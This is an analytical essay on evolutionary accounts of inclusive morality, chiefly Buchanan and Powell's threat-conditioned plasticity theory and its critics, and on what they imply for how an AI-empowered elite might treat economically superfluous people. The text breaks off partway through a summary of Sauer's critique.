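# Inclusive morality as a response to low outgroup threat: evolutionary accounts and what they imply for AI-empowered elites

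## The question and the ideas it needs

Evolutionary accounts of morality try to explain how people came to care about one another and why that care often stops at the edge of a group. On one such account, people extend moral concern to outsiders when life is safe and cooperation with them is beneficial, and withdraw it when outsiders seem dangerous or compete for the same goods. Its proponents developed it mainly to explain history, including the abolition of slavery, the growth of human rights and the periods of regression in between. It also applies to a case with little historical precedent, an AI-empowered elite, meaning a small group that controls highly capable AI and, through it, production and security. Such an elite might have little to fear from the rest of the population, which on this account would favour concern for them, but also little to gain from working with them, which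 would remove one reason for it. The question is what happens to concern for outsiders when the elite is safe and nobody needs most people's labour.

### Whose interests count, and why

The moral circle is the set of beings whose interests a person or society considers morally important. Inclusive morality extends that circle to people and some animals outside one's own group, and gives them moral standing for their own sake. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell define it as rejecting both the idea that moral standing can be limited by membership in a group, whether a race, a nation or a species, and the idea that outsiders count only because counting them serves one's own interests.

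The second condition excludes much decent behaviour. A government may treat a neighbouring people well because it trades with them or fears their army. Both reasons are strategic, meaning they depend on what the neighbours can contribute or what damage they can do, and they lapse when the neighbours lose that capacity. Concern for the neighbours' own sake doesn't depend on it. The two motives can therefore produce identical conduct for generations, and lead to different conduct only when the neighbours stop being useful or dangerous.

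Most people think it wrong to neglect an infant, even though it can neither repay help nor punish neglect. Strategic reasons could partly explain this, since an infant usually has parents who would retaliate and may grow up to be a useful neighbour. Those reasons are weaker for a severely disabled adult without family, and weaker still for a severely disabled foreigner. Buchanan and Powell argue that many people now think it wrong to neglect even people in these positions. They point to countries that keep paying for the legal rights of people with intellectual disabilities under economic strain, and to animal-cruelty laws that cost money to enforce and bring their supporters no material return.

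This is fair evidence that the motive exists, but it is less clear how much the motive would achieve on its own, because disabled people have relatives who vote, any taxpayer may become disabled, and most of the examples come from rich societies that can afford the expense. In a review of *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, the philosopher Allan Gibbard regards the origin of duties to people who contribute nothing to our cooperative schemes as a central puzzle of the book, and doubts that anyone yet has the full causal explanation.

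### Favouring one's own and hostility to others

Psychologists call a group that a person belongs to and identifies with an ingroup, and any other group an outgroup. An outgroup threat is a real or perceived danger that another group poses to the safety, resources, health or values of one's own group. A famous series of experiments shows that people can discriminate against outgroups without feeling threatened by them.

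The social psychologist Henri Tajfel wanted to find out how little it takes to make people discriminate. He, Billig and colleagues designed an experiment that ruled out both personal gain and earlier hostility (*Social categorization and intergroup behaviour*, 1971). *Minimal Group Effect*, by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, describes the procedure. Participants aged 14 and 15 guessed the number of dots on a screen, or said whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. The experimenters then privately told each participant which group he belonged to, such as the "overestimators" or the Klee group. They said the groups were based on the answers, but they had assigned them at random. Nobody knew who else was in his group. Each participant then divided money between anonymous others by choosing from tables of paired payments.

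The tables could separate motives that usually occur together. For example, one option might pay 19 points to a member of the chooser's own group and 25 to a member of the other group, while a second option pays 7 and 1. Both recipients get more under the first option, but only the second puts the chooser's group ahead. Tajfel's participants consistently favoured their own group, even when this reduced the two recipients' combined total.

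Later work has broadened the finding but made its interpretation less certain. Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup (2025), in *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, ran a version with 1,850 people, who chose repeatedly between keeping more for themselves and giving up a little so that another player gained a lot. The odds of a generous choice were about four and a half times higher when the other player belonged to the chooser's own group, and favouritism appeared in every country, though its size varied widely. The groups were not purely minimal, because participants had first competed against a member of the other group for a bonus. Favouritism was larger where governments were less effective, which fits the idea that insecurity narrows concern. But it was also larger in more religious and more individualistic countries, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

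Deschrijver and Ramsey (2025), in *Unequal resource division occurs in the absence of group division and identity*, questioned whether unequal treatment depends on groups. In seven experiments with over 1,400 people, they removed the groups and told participants only that one other person had made the same or a different estimate, picked the same or a different painting, or got the same or a different result from a coin flip. People still divided money unequally. In the three experiments that measured the gap directly, participants gave 43.1 per cent more to someone who matched them than to someone who differed. Tajfel's participants may therefore have been responding to similarities and differences between individuals, which the group labels merely supplied. On either reading, unequal treatment starts without any threat, so the absence of threat cannot be enough to end it.

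The unequal treatment could reflect favouritism towards one's own group or hostility to others. In *The Psychology of Prejudice*, the social psychologist Marilynn Brewer (1999) separated these two attitudes, which her field had tended to treat as one. Her best-known evidence comes from a survey she carried out with Donald Campbell of 30 ethnic groups in East Africa. Almost every group rated itself above all the others on traits such as honesty and trustworthiness. Yet groups with higher self-regard did not tend to keep more social distance from outsiders; the correlation across the 30 groups was about zero.

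Brewer also cited experiments in which the bias nearly disappeared once participants had to hand out costs instead of rewards, as if they were willing to favour their own group but reluctant to hurt the other. That evidence now looks weaker, because a 2017 review of four decades of minimal group studies, summarised by Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues, found that only a few studies confirm the pattern and others do not. The distinction between favouring one's own group and hurting another has held up better. In *The nasty neighbor effect in humans*, Romano, Gross and De Dreu studied people in 51 nations who could spend money on taking from others or on protecting themselves. Participants spent more against members of their own group than against outsiders or strangers, and this was independent of how much they favoured their own group in matters of trust. People seem to direct aggression at their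 competitors, who may well belong to their own group.

Brewer expected ingroup loyalty and outgroup hostility to occur together under certain conditions, including threat. She cited a South African study in which Black participants who identified more strongly with their own group held more negative attitudes toward Afrikaners, with whom they perceived a conflict, but not toward English-speaking whites. She wrote that people can view an outgroup with indifference, sympathy or even admiration when there is no conflict.

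Indifference matters here because it can do a great deal of damage without any ill will. Greenwald and Pettigrew argued in *With malice toward none* (2014) that people can produce unequal treatment as readily by helping members of an advantaged group as by harming anyone else. An elite that felt perfectly safe might have no reason to hate outsiders but still spend everything on its own members.

### Adaptation and plasticity

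An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped its bearers survive and reproduce. It may or may not still be useful today. The ancestral environment is the conditions in which the adaptation evolved. For human morality, most theorists take this to be life in small hunter-gatherer groups during the middle and late Pleistocene, which ended about 11,700 years ago.

Natural selection can favour a capacity to develop differently in different surroundings, which biologists call adaptive plasticity. Spadefoot toads in the deserts of the American Southwest lay their eggs in pools that may dry up within weeks. Most of their tadpoles become omnivores that develop slowly and graze on algae and debris. But a tadpole with the same genes can instead grow large jaw muscles, become a carnivore and mature much faster if it eats a lot of fairy shrimp early on. Shrimp tend to be most abundant in the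 pools that dry soonest, so a diet of shrimp is a cue that time is short. This plasticity evolves only if both kinds of pool turned up often enough in the past and the cue was a reasonably good guide to which kind a tadpole was in.

The tadpole's jaw is a case of developmental plasticity, in which a cue acts during growth and the result largely stays. A tadpole that darts away from a passing shadow is also responding to a cue, but the response doesn't change it lastingly. Human attitudes to outsiders could work in either way. A child who grows up amid raids and epidemics may become a wary adult and remain one after the danger has gone. Or an adult of any upbringing may become suspicious on hearing bad news and relax when the news improves. The experiments in *Preschoolers Favor Their Ingroup When Resources Are Limited* (2018) seem to show a momentary response. When there were enough toys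 for an equal split, nearly all the children gave one toy to each of two puppets, whatever group the puppets belonged to, but they leaned towards their own group when there were too few.

Theorists do not always make clear which of these they mean. Gibbard describes Buchanan and Powell's proposal as a toggle that harsh conditions switch one way and mild conditions the other, which sounds momentary. But in the passage he quotes, they describe a trait that "develops" when people detect certain cues, which sounds more like how the tadpole's jaw forms.

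The difference affects both how to read the evidence and what to forecast. Showing adults an alarming article and measuring their attitudes ten minutes later tests the momentary claim but provides little evidence about the developmental one. If early surroundings determine how inclusive people's concern is, an elite that grew up in safety would keep its inclusive habits in a changed world, though its children might not. If concern instead follows the latest signals, it could contract within a single political season, and a false alarm could cause this as easily as a true one.

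### People whose labour nobody needs

A population is economically superfluous when the people who control production do not need its labour. An unemployed welder may be hired next month, but a superfluous welder has no such prospect, whatever the state of the business cycle. The term refers only to labour, so superfluous people might still vote, own land, riot or have relatives in the elite, and any of these could affect how others treat them.

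No such population exists at national scale in December 2026. In the United States, the unemployment rate for November was 4.0 per cent, or 6.9 million people, according to the official figures in Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). The economist Guy Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, puts the share of prime-working-age Americans with a job at 80.7 per cent. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, and Michael Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reported that the labour force had shrunk by a million in a year. A shrinking labour force could be an early sign of people giving up on work that no longer exists. But Berger doubts that it is really shrinking, and an analyst Rainey quotes drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same report, that the economy cannot add many jobs because few idle people are left to hire.

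The International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, projected a global unemployment rate of 4.9 per cent for 2026, or 186 million people, in *Global job quality stagnates despite resilient growth*. Young people are in a worse position. *After post-pandemic improvement, youth unemployment is rising again* (Global Issues, 2026) reported that some 257 million people aged 15 to 24, a fifth of the age group, were not in employment, education or training in 2025. The share was 19.7 per cent two years earlier, so it hardly changed while AI progressed very fast. Some of these young people may be close to superfluous where they live, but the superfluous population remains hypothetical, so evidence about how others would treat it has to come from cases that only partly resemble it.

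Four views of what governs the moral circle give different predictions for that case. According to threat-conditioned plasticity, Buchanan and Powell's theory, people develop exclusive moralities where they detect signs of dangerous or competing outsiders, and can develop inclusive ones where such signs are absent. According to the fixed-limits view, evolution left humans with a tribal moral psychology that culture can make more inclusive only up to a limit, however safe life becomes. The interdependence view is that concern spreads as far as mutually profitable cooperation does, and because of it. The leverage view is that powerful people give consideration to those who can hurt them or withhold something they want, and to others only by accident.

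Interdependence and leverage can go together. According to Buchanan and Powell, the philosopher Philip Kitcher thinks that moral progress brings former outsiders into the circle of cooperators, and that gross inequality cannot last now that the poor have the technology to retaliate violently. Buchanan and Powell reply that exploited groups often cannot make their exploiters' lives unpleasant enough to force a change.

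## The adaptive plasticity account: exclusion as a response to cues of threat

The adaptive plasticity account began as a reply to a pessimistic argument about human nature. Many evolutionary theorists think that morality first spread among hunter-gatherer bands because it helped the members of a band cooperate. Cooperation tends to break down unless somebody punishes cheats, but punishing puts whoever does it at a disadvantage. Buchanan and Powell report that a growing number of theorists think a disposition to punish could spread only if bands that had it kept destroying or displacing bands that lacked it. If so, kindness within the group and hostility toward outsiders both originated in war.

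Some writers, whom Buchanan and Powell call evoconservatives, infer that concern for outsiders goes against human nature and will therefore stay weak or soon collapse. The philosopher Hanno Sauer describes them as holding that certain progressive developments conflict with our inherited psychology, and that this has conservative implications for morals and politics. By 2015, Buchanan and Powell had begun to oppose this view by describing moral progress as a series of "inclusivist shifts". They proposed a mechanism for these shifts in *Toward a naturalistic theory of moral progress* (2016) and elaborated it in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*. Buchanan revised parts of it in *Our Moral Fate* (2020).

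### The inclusivist anomaly

If morality evolved through war between bands, much of present-day morality should not exist. Buchanan and Powell call this the inclusivist anomaly. Besides the protection of animals and severely disabled people, they give two other examples. Many people now think that a moral rule must apply to everyone alike unless there is a relevant difference between cases, and they no longer accept race or sex as such a difference. Many also believe in human rights, which a person has regardless of their group or what they can contribute. It is hard to see how any of this would have helped a Pleistocene band. A band that gave animals moral standing would have gone short of meat and hides, and one that extended its rules to its rivals would have been vulnerable to any that did not reciprocate.

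Buchanan and Powell object to the idea that inclusive morality is a side effect of traits that evolved for other reasons, such as empathy or a liking for consistency. People had these traits for tens of thousands of years, they argue, during which very few had anything like an inclusive morality. They also question the idea that pictures of distant suffering set off an empathy that evolved for companions. Most victims of the Rwandan genocide died within arm's reach of their killers, many of whom were their neighbours, so closeness does not guarantee sympathy. People's tendency to copy what is common or prestigious can explain how an established inclusive norm spreads, but not how it became common or prestigious in the first place.

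The objection about timing is weaker than it looks. Buchanan and Powell concede that a side effect can appear long after the trait that produces it, if the environment has to change first. They complain that nobody has identified the change. But their own theory includes such a change, the arrival of safety and plenty, and a defender of the side-effect view could cite it too.

Buchanan and Powell think the rival explanations leave out a capacity they call open-ended normativity. This is the ability to reflect on moral norms, revise them and change one's behaviour accordingly, even when this reduces one's reproductive success. It applies to norms about who has moral standing as well as what people owe to those who have it. They infer that the capacity exists from the fact that people have made such revisions. This is reasonable, but it means that the capacity cannot explain much until someone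 describes how it works. Gibbard raises this problem in his review of Buchanan and Powell, asking why reflection led towards inclusion when people might revise their norms in many directions, some of them for the worse. He also quotes their admission that it is "not obvious" how a properly evolutionary framework could accommodate the capacity.

The theory therefore has two parts. Open-ended normativity does the work of extending concern, and an evolved plasticity determines whether it gets the chance.

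### The water flea

Some species of water flea grow spines and a helmet only if they detect chemical traces of predators in the water where they develop. Armour takes energy to build and slows the flea down, so a flea in safe water is better off without it. Buchanan and Powell propose that exclusive morality, like this armour, develops in response to signs of danger, when people detect cues that in the past reliably accompanied attack or exploitation by outsiders, competition with them for resources, or infection from them.

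In this comparison, the flea's armour stands for exclusion. Inclusion is only the absence of exclusion, so it does not imply goodwill towards outsiders.

Exclusion has disadvantages too. A band that met all strangers with hostility would lose trade, marriage partners and allies, and would probably end up in more fights. If dangerous periods alternated with calm ones, a band that always excluded outsiders would get through the dangerous periods but miss the gains of the calm ones, while a band that always welcomed them would prosper until the first dangerous period. A band that could change its response would do nearly as well as the better of the two in each period, falling short when it misjudged the danger. As with the spadefoot tadpoles, this flexibility would evolve only if both kinds of period occurred often enough.

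Buchanan and Powell cite archaeological research suggesting that long-distance trade is older than language, and note that hunter-gatherers fairly commonly marry into other groups and form military alliances with them. People who feared and attacked every stranger could not have done any of this. Buchanan (2020), in *Précis*, a summary of *Our Moral Fate*, goes further and denies that there was a single ancestral environment. On his account, the pressure towards tribalism varied across places and times, and in some places peaceful dealings with neighbours brought substantial benefits.

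Still, they think that exclusion was usually the better response, because of three conditions that were common in the ancestral environment:

1. Scattered groups competed severely for resources, and produced so little that sharing with outsiders was dangerously expensive.
2. Groups had no markets or security arrangements through which they could cooperate peacefully with one another, although each band had effective ways of restraining bullies among its own members.
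3. Outsiders brought a high risk of infection by parasites, both biological and social. Biological parasites are germs to which the group has little immunity. Social parasites are newcomers who take without contributing, or who do not know or respect the group's norms.

Including social parasites widens the idea of threat considerably, because someone who is neither violent nor infectious can still count as a danger just by consuming more than they contribute.

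Humans also differ from fleas in how they detect danger. A flea responds to chemicals in the water, while people mostly learn about other groups from what they are told. This spares them the risk of finding out for themselves, but it makes mistakes more likely and allows others to mislead them. Culture can therefore also redraw the boundary between groups, so that people come to treat some of their fellow citizens as outsiders.

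Buchanan and Powell at first call the mechanism a toggle, but quickly qualify the term, because a morality can be more or less inclusive, and can be inclusive in one respect and exclusive in another. They suggest that a dial may be a better image, and that a plant adjusting its growth to the angle of the sunlight may be a better comparison than the water flea. They add that their theory doesn't depend on the choice. That seems right for degrees of inclusion, but the flea is a doubtful model for another reason. The philosopher of biology Clarke (2019) points out in *The Space Between* that a water flea can develop armour only during a short period, after which its form is fixed for life. She thinks a response that can go on and off throughout a person's lifetime would serve Buchanan and Powell's argument better.

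Their historical cases support her view, since propaganda could turn adults against their neighbours within a few years only if people can still change long after childhood. Buchanan and Powell say that the exact developmental pathway is unknown, and that the theory requires only that some such pathway exists and works fairly reliably. This claim may be enough to rebut the evoconservatives, but it is too general to support a forecast.

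### Why false alarms are favoured

Any system that detects danger will make mistakes, and some do more harm than others. Buchanan and Powell draw here on error management theory, from the psychologists Haselton and Nettle. A band that mistook a harmless stranger for a dangerous one lost a chance to trade, whereas people might die if it made the opposite mistake. Selection would therefore favour a bias towards suspicion, even though this bias made people wrong more often.

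Buchanan and Powell put this in words only, but the algebra is short. Let *p* be the probability that a stranger is dangerous, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a missed threat. Guarding against the stranger is a mistake only if he is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. Welcoming him is a mistake only if he is dangerous, so its expected cost is *p* × *M*. Guarding is cheaper when

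(1 − *p*) × *F* < *p* × *M*, which means when *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

The right-hand side is the threshold *p\**, the probability of danger above which suspicion is the better policy. If a band loses 1 unit from a missed exchange and 19 from a surprise raid, *p\** is 1/20, or 5 per cent. When 10 per cent of strangers are raiders, a band that guards against every stranger loses 0.9 units per encounter on average, while one that welcomes every stranger loses 1.9. The band should therefore guard, even though nine in ten of the strangers it guards against are not raiders.

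The threshold depends on what strangers have to offer as much as on the harm they can do:

| Situation | Cost of false alarm (*F*) | Cost of missed threat (*M*) | Threshold (*p\**) | Better response if 10% of strangers are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest trade, deadly raids | 1 | 19 | 5% | Guard |
| Valuable trade, deadly raids | 6 | 19 | 24% | Welcome |
| Almost nothing to gain, deadly raids | 0.1 | 19 | about 0.5% | Guard |
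| Modest trade, minor thefts | 1 | 1 | 50% | Welcome |

The row with almost nothing to gain is closest to the position of an elite that no longer needs anyone's labour. If the elite loses nothing by shutting people out, the threshold falls towards zero, and the slightest suspicion is enough to justify exclusion. The only exception is when those people can do no harm either. Neither mistake then has any consequence for the elite, and the formula favours neither guarding against them nor welcoming them. People do not necessarily follow the formula, however. If selection set the threshold, it did so for ancestral stakes, and people may still be as suspicious as they would be if any stranger might lead a raid.

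*F* may also be larger than Buchanan and Powell assume. They say that a false alarm "merely" meant lost opportunities, but elsewhere they count destructive conflict among the harms of exclusion. They also cite the political scientist Robert Jervis on how one side's defensive measures can look like aggression to the other and provoke the attack they were meant to prevent. If a false alarm can start a war, it may be nearly as harmful as a missed threat. With *F* at 10 and *M* at 19, the threshold would be 34 per cent. The bias towards suspicion therefore depends on how harmful each kind of error was to our ancestors, which nobody has measured.

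The way people generalise gives this account some support. The psychologist Lawrence Hirschfeld found that young children tend to sort people into kinds and assume that members of a kind share a hidden nature that governs their behaviour. The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie argues that people then generalise from a single violent act to the whole group, but not from a single act of kindness. One would expect this asymmetry from a device for avoiding danger, but not from a general habit of sorting living things into kinds, which would lead people to generalise about good and bad behaviour alike.

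### Luxury, erosion and manufactured threat

Buchanan and Powell derive three hypotheses from the model. The luxury-good hypothesis is that inclusive morality is likely to be widespread and stable only where people have overcome the harsh conditions of the ancestral environment. The erosion hypothesis is that gains in inclusion can be lost if those conditions return, or if enough people believe they have. The false-belief hypothesis is that ordinary cognitive biases and bad sources of information can convince people that conditions are harsh when they are not, especially if powerful people have an interest in spreading that belief.

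By calling inclusion a "luxury", Buchanan and Powell mean only that people adopt it when conditions are favourable, not that it is trivial or dispensable. Gibbard, in his review, finds the term strange for that meaning. Conditions became more favourable as better farming and the division of labour raised output, so that sharing with strangers required less sacrifice. Markets and law let strangers deal with one another peacefully, and medicine reduced the fear of infection. Buchanan and Powell also think that exclusion tends to perpetuate the disease, poverty and conflict that provoke it.

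*Our Moral Fate* shifts the emphasis. Buchanan argues that humans eventually became so good at remaking their surroundings that they achieved what he calls surplus reproductive success. Groups no longer lived close to extinction, so they could hold moral commitments that did nothing for their reproduction. *Debating Buchanan's Our Moral Fate* explains that the luxury in this later version is the widespread and relatively free use of critical moral reasoning. The change matters because a surplus only permits inclusive morality, and a rich society can use its surplus for anything else instead.

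Buchanan and Powell describe two ways leaders can erode inclusive morality. Leaders can make conditions harsh by starting conflicts that destroy trade and public health, or they can leave conditions as they are and persuade people that enemies surround them. Persuasion usually begins by marking some people off as a separate group. Propagandists then present the group as less than human, and very often as a source of disease. The Nazis depicted Jews as bacilli and plague-carrying rats, and the propagandists behind the Rwandan genocide called Tutsis cockroaches. On Buchanan and Powell's account, these images both arouse the fear of infection and remove the inhibition against harming a fellow human being. They also see such propaganda as indirect evidence of moral progress, because nobody would need to tell people that their victims were not human if people did not already think that human beings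 as such deserve consideration.

Propagandists can even use inclusive moral teachings to exclude people. A manual for teachers in the Third Reich instructed them to teach the Golden Rule, but only as a rule for treating racial comrades. Acting on a belief in enemies can also make it true. Fascist Italy, Nazi Germany and militarist Japan acted on the doctrine that nations must dominate or perish, which put their opponents in real danger. The democracies then produced dehumanising propaganda too, partly to justify bombing civilians.

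The eugenics movement of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries is the closest of their examples to the case of a superfluous population. Many of its targets were poor or disabled people with little power to hurt anyone, but eugenicists described them as a threat to civilisation. They claimed that people with bad heredity were breeding faster than everyone else, and calculated how much wealth generations of "defectives" would consume. Some predicted that society would return to primitive scarcity. The "useless eaters" of this literature correspond to the social parasites of the ancestral environment. So people's dependence can itself be presented as a threat, if someone has a reason to do so.

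In *Our Moral Fate*, an interview that shares the book's title, Buchanan told Laughlin that people have overlooked one harm of extreme inequality, which is that it gives a small minority control over the social environment and therefore over the kind of morality that flourishes among everyone else. He is mainly worried there about what the powerful do to other people's morality. But members of an elite also live in the environment they have made, and may come to believe their own propaganda.

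### The British campaign against slavery

The main historical case in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* is the campaign that led Parliament to ban the slave trade in 1807 and slavery in most of the empire in 1833. The abolitionists faced many people in Britain who believed that Africans were not rational enough to have natural rights, and many others who preferred not to think about the matter. Opponents also predicted that freed slaves would attack their former masters and that emancipation would ruin the economy. Buchanan and Powell think these predictions may have been as powerful as outright racism.

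To answer the claim about rationality, the campaigners organised speaking tours and paid for books and articles in which former slaves could argue their own case. To overcome complacency, they sent artists onto slave ships under false pretences to draw the conditions in which captives crossed the Atlantic, and distributed copies of the drawings widely. Because the public deferred to the clergy, they courted clergymen and gave them ready-made sermons. All of this depended on printing, a recent rise in literacy, freedom of expression and a government that responded to public opinion.

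Buchanan and Powell think the case fits the luxury-good hypothesis because Britain was by then richer and more secure than ever before. The case is also good evidence that concern for outsiders can prevail over self-interest, since abolition was expensive and the people it helped could offer the British public little in return. But it is a less straightforward test of how threat affects moral concern. When Parliament banned the slave trade, Britain had been at war with France for most of the previous fourteen years and had recently feared invasion. If any serious threat narrows moral concern, such a law should have been unlikely then. One could answer that people withdraw concern only from the group they fear, and that the British feared the French, not enslaved Africans. This is plausible and agrees with the South African study that Brewer cited, but it is a narrower claim than that inclusion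 requires generally mild conditions.

The timing of abolition shows at most that safety and wealth helped, and Buchanan and Powell do not claim more. They try to identify necessary conditions for inclusive morality and say explicitly that these are not sufficient. Favourable surroundings "create a space" for inclusion, but whether people become more inclusive also depends on incentives to cooperate with strangers, better moral reasoning and techniques for seeing things from another person's point of view. Old habits can also outlast the conditions that produced them. Their example is the honour culture of the American South. Herders brought it from places where men had to defend their own livestock, and it persisted long after there were police to protect the animals.

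They also accept that people who feel no threat may still treat outsiders purely according to what they can gain from them. They write that there is "every reason to think" that strategic self-interest governed attitudes to outsiders through most of prehistory and history, even where relations were peaceful. They regard favouritism towards one's own group as older than hostility to others and less sensitive to circumstances. The theory does not guarantee that moral concern will sustain peaceful dealings with outsiders once people no longer benefit from them.

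### From "could have evolved" to "did evolve"

So far the argument shows that a conditional response to outsiders could have evolved and would have been useful. Buchanan and Powell call this a "how possibly" explanation. They say evidence from psychology, anthropology and history constrains it, so it is not a just-so story. They cite the finding that ethnocentrism is more common where infectious disease is more common, and experiments in which people from market societies treat strangers more fairly. Both findings can be interpreted in other ways, and neither would show how the response originated. People could learn to be wary of outsiders in dangerous places without an evolved mechanism for it.

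Clarke argues that there is a long "evidential distance" between the traces that early humans left, such as bones and footprints, and any claim about what they felt towards their neighbours. Several explanations fit the same traces. Buchanan and Powell take it as a sign of innateness that children in many cultures favour their own group from about the age of three. Clarke responds that children could have learned this preference by then. Those who are cared for mainly by relatives, in fairly segregated societies, may notice that they usually get what they want from people who look like them. She claims only that the data do not rule this out.

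Buchanan and Powell consider two accounts of how the capacity arose. On the "solitary origins" account, the earliest humans lived in tiny families that rarely met anyone else. They could safely be kind to everyone, since almost everyone they met was a relative, and people learned to discriminate only later, when groups grew and came into contact. On the "social origins" account, humans lived in competing groups from the start, were kind only to members of their own group, and later acquired an ability to override their hostility when they had something to gain.

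They think social origins are more likely, partly because of evidence from other apes. Humans are equally closely related to chimpanzees, whose groups raid and kill one another, and to bonobos, whose groups are relatively peaceful. But bonobos have smaller skulls and teeth and shorter faces than chimpanzees, features that also appear in domesticated animals as a by-product of selection for tameness. This suggests that bonobos became peaceful after their ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, and that the ancestor humans share with both was more like a chimpanzee. The argument is ingenious, but it is far from direct evidence about humans.

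Which account is true does not matter for their dispute with the evoconservatives, because humans end up flexible under either. It could matter a great deal for a secure elite with no use for outsiders. If kindness to everyone came first, removing the threat might be enough to bring it back. If kindness was restricted from the start, and people learned to extend it only where they stood to gain, an elite with nothing to gain would have no evolved reason to extend it.

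Buchanan and Powell say their rejection of pessimism can stand even if the evolutionary account is wrong, because it requires only that humans have a flexible capacity that allows inclusive responses under some conditions. The capacity need not be an adaptation. Perhaps calm periods in the ancestral environment were too rare or too short for selection to produce a conditional response, and people can be inclusive for some other reason. This is a sound defence of the claim that inclusion is possible, and the spread of human rights and animal protection supports that claim however the capacity arose.

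But without the evolutionary story, Buchanan and Powell lose their reason to expect that particular cues, such as infection, scarcity and free-riding, would narrow moral concern, and that people would err on the side of suspicion. These expectations become guesses to check against the behaviour of living people. Checking them is difficult because Buchanan and Powell allow both that people can perceive threats that do not exist and that culture can sustain exclusion in safe conditions, so almost any outbreak of intolerance can be explained in one of these two ways. They reply that no single observation has to be able to refute a theory, and that the fair test is how much of moral progress and regression it helps to explain. That test is too lenient for forecasting. A stricter one would measure how threatened people feel separately from how they treat outsiders, then check whether a change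 in the first produces a change in the second.

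## Rival views: fixed limits, cultural evolution and institutions

Some critics of Buchanan and Powell think people are less flexible than the plasticity theory requires. Others accept that people are flexible enough but doubt that this flexibility explains concern for outsiders, or that such concern does as much good as well-designed institutions do. These views also imply different predictions about what would happen if people stopped feeling safe or needing one another while courts, markets and elections continued as before.

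### Group loyalty as a ceiling

Buchanan and Powell call several writers evoconservatives, including the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and the philosopher Stephen Asma. The evoconservative argument is that our ancestors tended to leave more descendants if they cared for relatives and for companions who returned favours. Those who cared as much about strangers gave help and got little back. Selection therefore favoured moral emotions with a narrow range. Buchanan and Powell quote Asma's claim that these emotions "cannot stretch indefinitely" to cover strangers and animals, and Haidt's that love within groups "may be the most we can accomplish".

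Research on charitable giving supports part of this. Sauer (2019), in *Butchering Benevolence*, cites findings that people feel strongly for one identifiable person in need but much less for two, and that they doubt they can help anyone when they know they cannot help everyone. Neither response depends on fear of the people in need, so making donors safer would probably not remove either.

Buchanan and Powell find four separate claims in evoconservative writing:

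1. Inclusive morality is a mere aspiration that has little effect on conduct.
2. Inclusive gains do not last.
3. Societies have already reached the limit of inclusion, or soon will.
4. Attempts at inclusion will meet resistance from older, exclusive tendencies.

They largely accept the fourth, but think it is about as helpful as advice to "proceed with caution" with a new technology. Against the others, they cite the inclusivist anomaly and point out that an adaptation need not be fixed. They add that if selection had fixed the scope of concern, most people should deny strangers any moral consideration, a more extreme conclusion than evoconservatives usually draw.

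Buchanan and Powell's best reply is that treating people decently does not require loving them. The legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner argue that international law should not rest on cosmopolitan principles, because individuals' altruism does not extend to distant people. Buchanan and Powell think this does not follow, since institutions can lead people to treat foreigners as equals whatever they feel. For example, a taxpayer can fund a stranger's hospital treatment without ever thinking about the stranger.

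This reply counters the idea of a fixed limit on how inclusively people can act, but it leaves open whether there is a limit on how inclusively they can feel. A limit on feeling would matter if the people in charge of an institution could abolish it whenever they no longer wanted to pay for it. Sauer suggests that people can also form group loyalties around harmless divisions, such as supporting Manchester United or Liverpool, which have little to do with wealth or status, whereas both would separate an AI-empowered elite from everyone else.

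### Peace without impartial concern

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu favour research into biomedical moral enhancement, meaning drugs or other biological interventions that would make people more altruistic. They accept that hostility to outsiders responds to threat, but object that people can stop being hostile to outsiders without including them morally.

Persson and Savulescu (2019), in *The evolution of moral progress and biomedical moral enhancement*, start from Buchanan and Powell's own statement that self-interest governed most dealings with outsiders in the past. If a group stops fearing its neighbours, it can trade with those who have something useful to offer, but it has no new reason to care about the others. Reflection on moral norms need not change this, because the group might conclude only that it should extend its self-interested bargains to more people.

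Buchanan and Powell concede that reducing threat does not automatically produce deep inclusion. Persson and Savulescu see a more serious problem in Buchanan and Powell's description of altruism and exclusion as two aspects of the same adaptation. If altruism is inseparable from partiality, people could never feel impartial concern, however safe they were.

In an earlier paper, *Moral hard-wiring and moral enhancement* (2017), Persson and Savulescu describe human concern as strongest for close kin, weaker for acquaintances and very weak for strangers. This pattern doesn't depend on having an enemy. They note that nepotism thrives in courts and palaces because the greatest power and the highest status are scarce even where everything else is plentiful. When a community has no outside threat, its leading families compete with one another for that power and status. An elite with unlimited material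 wealth might therefore still feel that it had nothing to spare.

Persson and Savulescu think two other habits of mind also have evolved roots. People tend to judge that doing harm is worse than failing to help, and that whoever first takes or makes something has a right to keep it. These habits allow a rich person to leave others destitute without hating them or feeling guilty. Persson and Savulescu use them to explain why the world tolerates extreme inequality, and why only a few rich democracies have met the United Nations' target of giving 0.7 per cent of national income in aid. The aid figures fit their explanation, although voters may also doubt that aid works.

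Buchanan and Powell can answer that people already protect animals and severely disabled people, from whom they gain little. Persson and Savulescu reply that laws and declarations have changed more than behaviour has. A European Union treaty requires member states to pay "full regard" to animal welfare, yet farmers there breed and kill billions of animals for food. Buchanan and Powell regard the trend as real and such gaps as signs that it is incomplete. Both descriptions are fair, but the gap is widest where inclusion would be most expensive, which suggests that the motive to include others is real but weak.

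The theory leaves room for impartial concern, despite the charge that it doesn't. Buchanan and Powell rely on people's ability to revise their norms, and a person can follow a principle that goes beyond their sympathies. But this reply depends mostly on that ability, which they call open-ended normativity and explain less than any other part of the theory.

Persson and Savulescu think altruism can extend beyond the group. In their view, even if it evolved through conflict, it can persist in peacetime, and they expect it to spread to outsiders who cooperate with the group, because those outsiders bring benefits. They also think people can choose to imagine another person's pain vividly, which tends to arouse sympathy unless fear, disgust or contempt gets in the way. People whom an AI-empowered elite no longer needed would have few benefits to offer, so they would depend on the elite's willingness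 to imagine their pain vividly.

### Inclusion where people need it most

Sauer argues that Buchanan and Powell give the conservatives nearly everything they want. His argument runs as follows:

1. Inclusive attitudes flourish only where life is prosperous and stable. This is Buchanan and Powell's luxury-good hypothesis.
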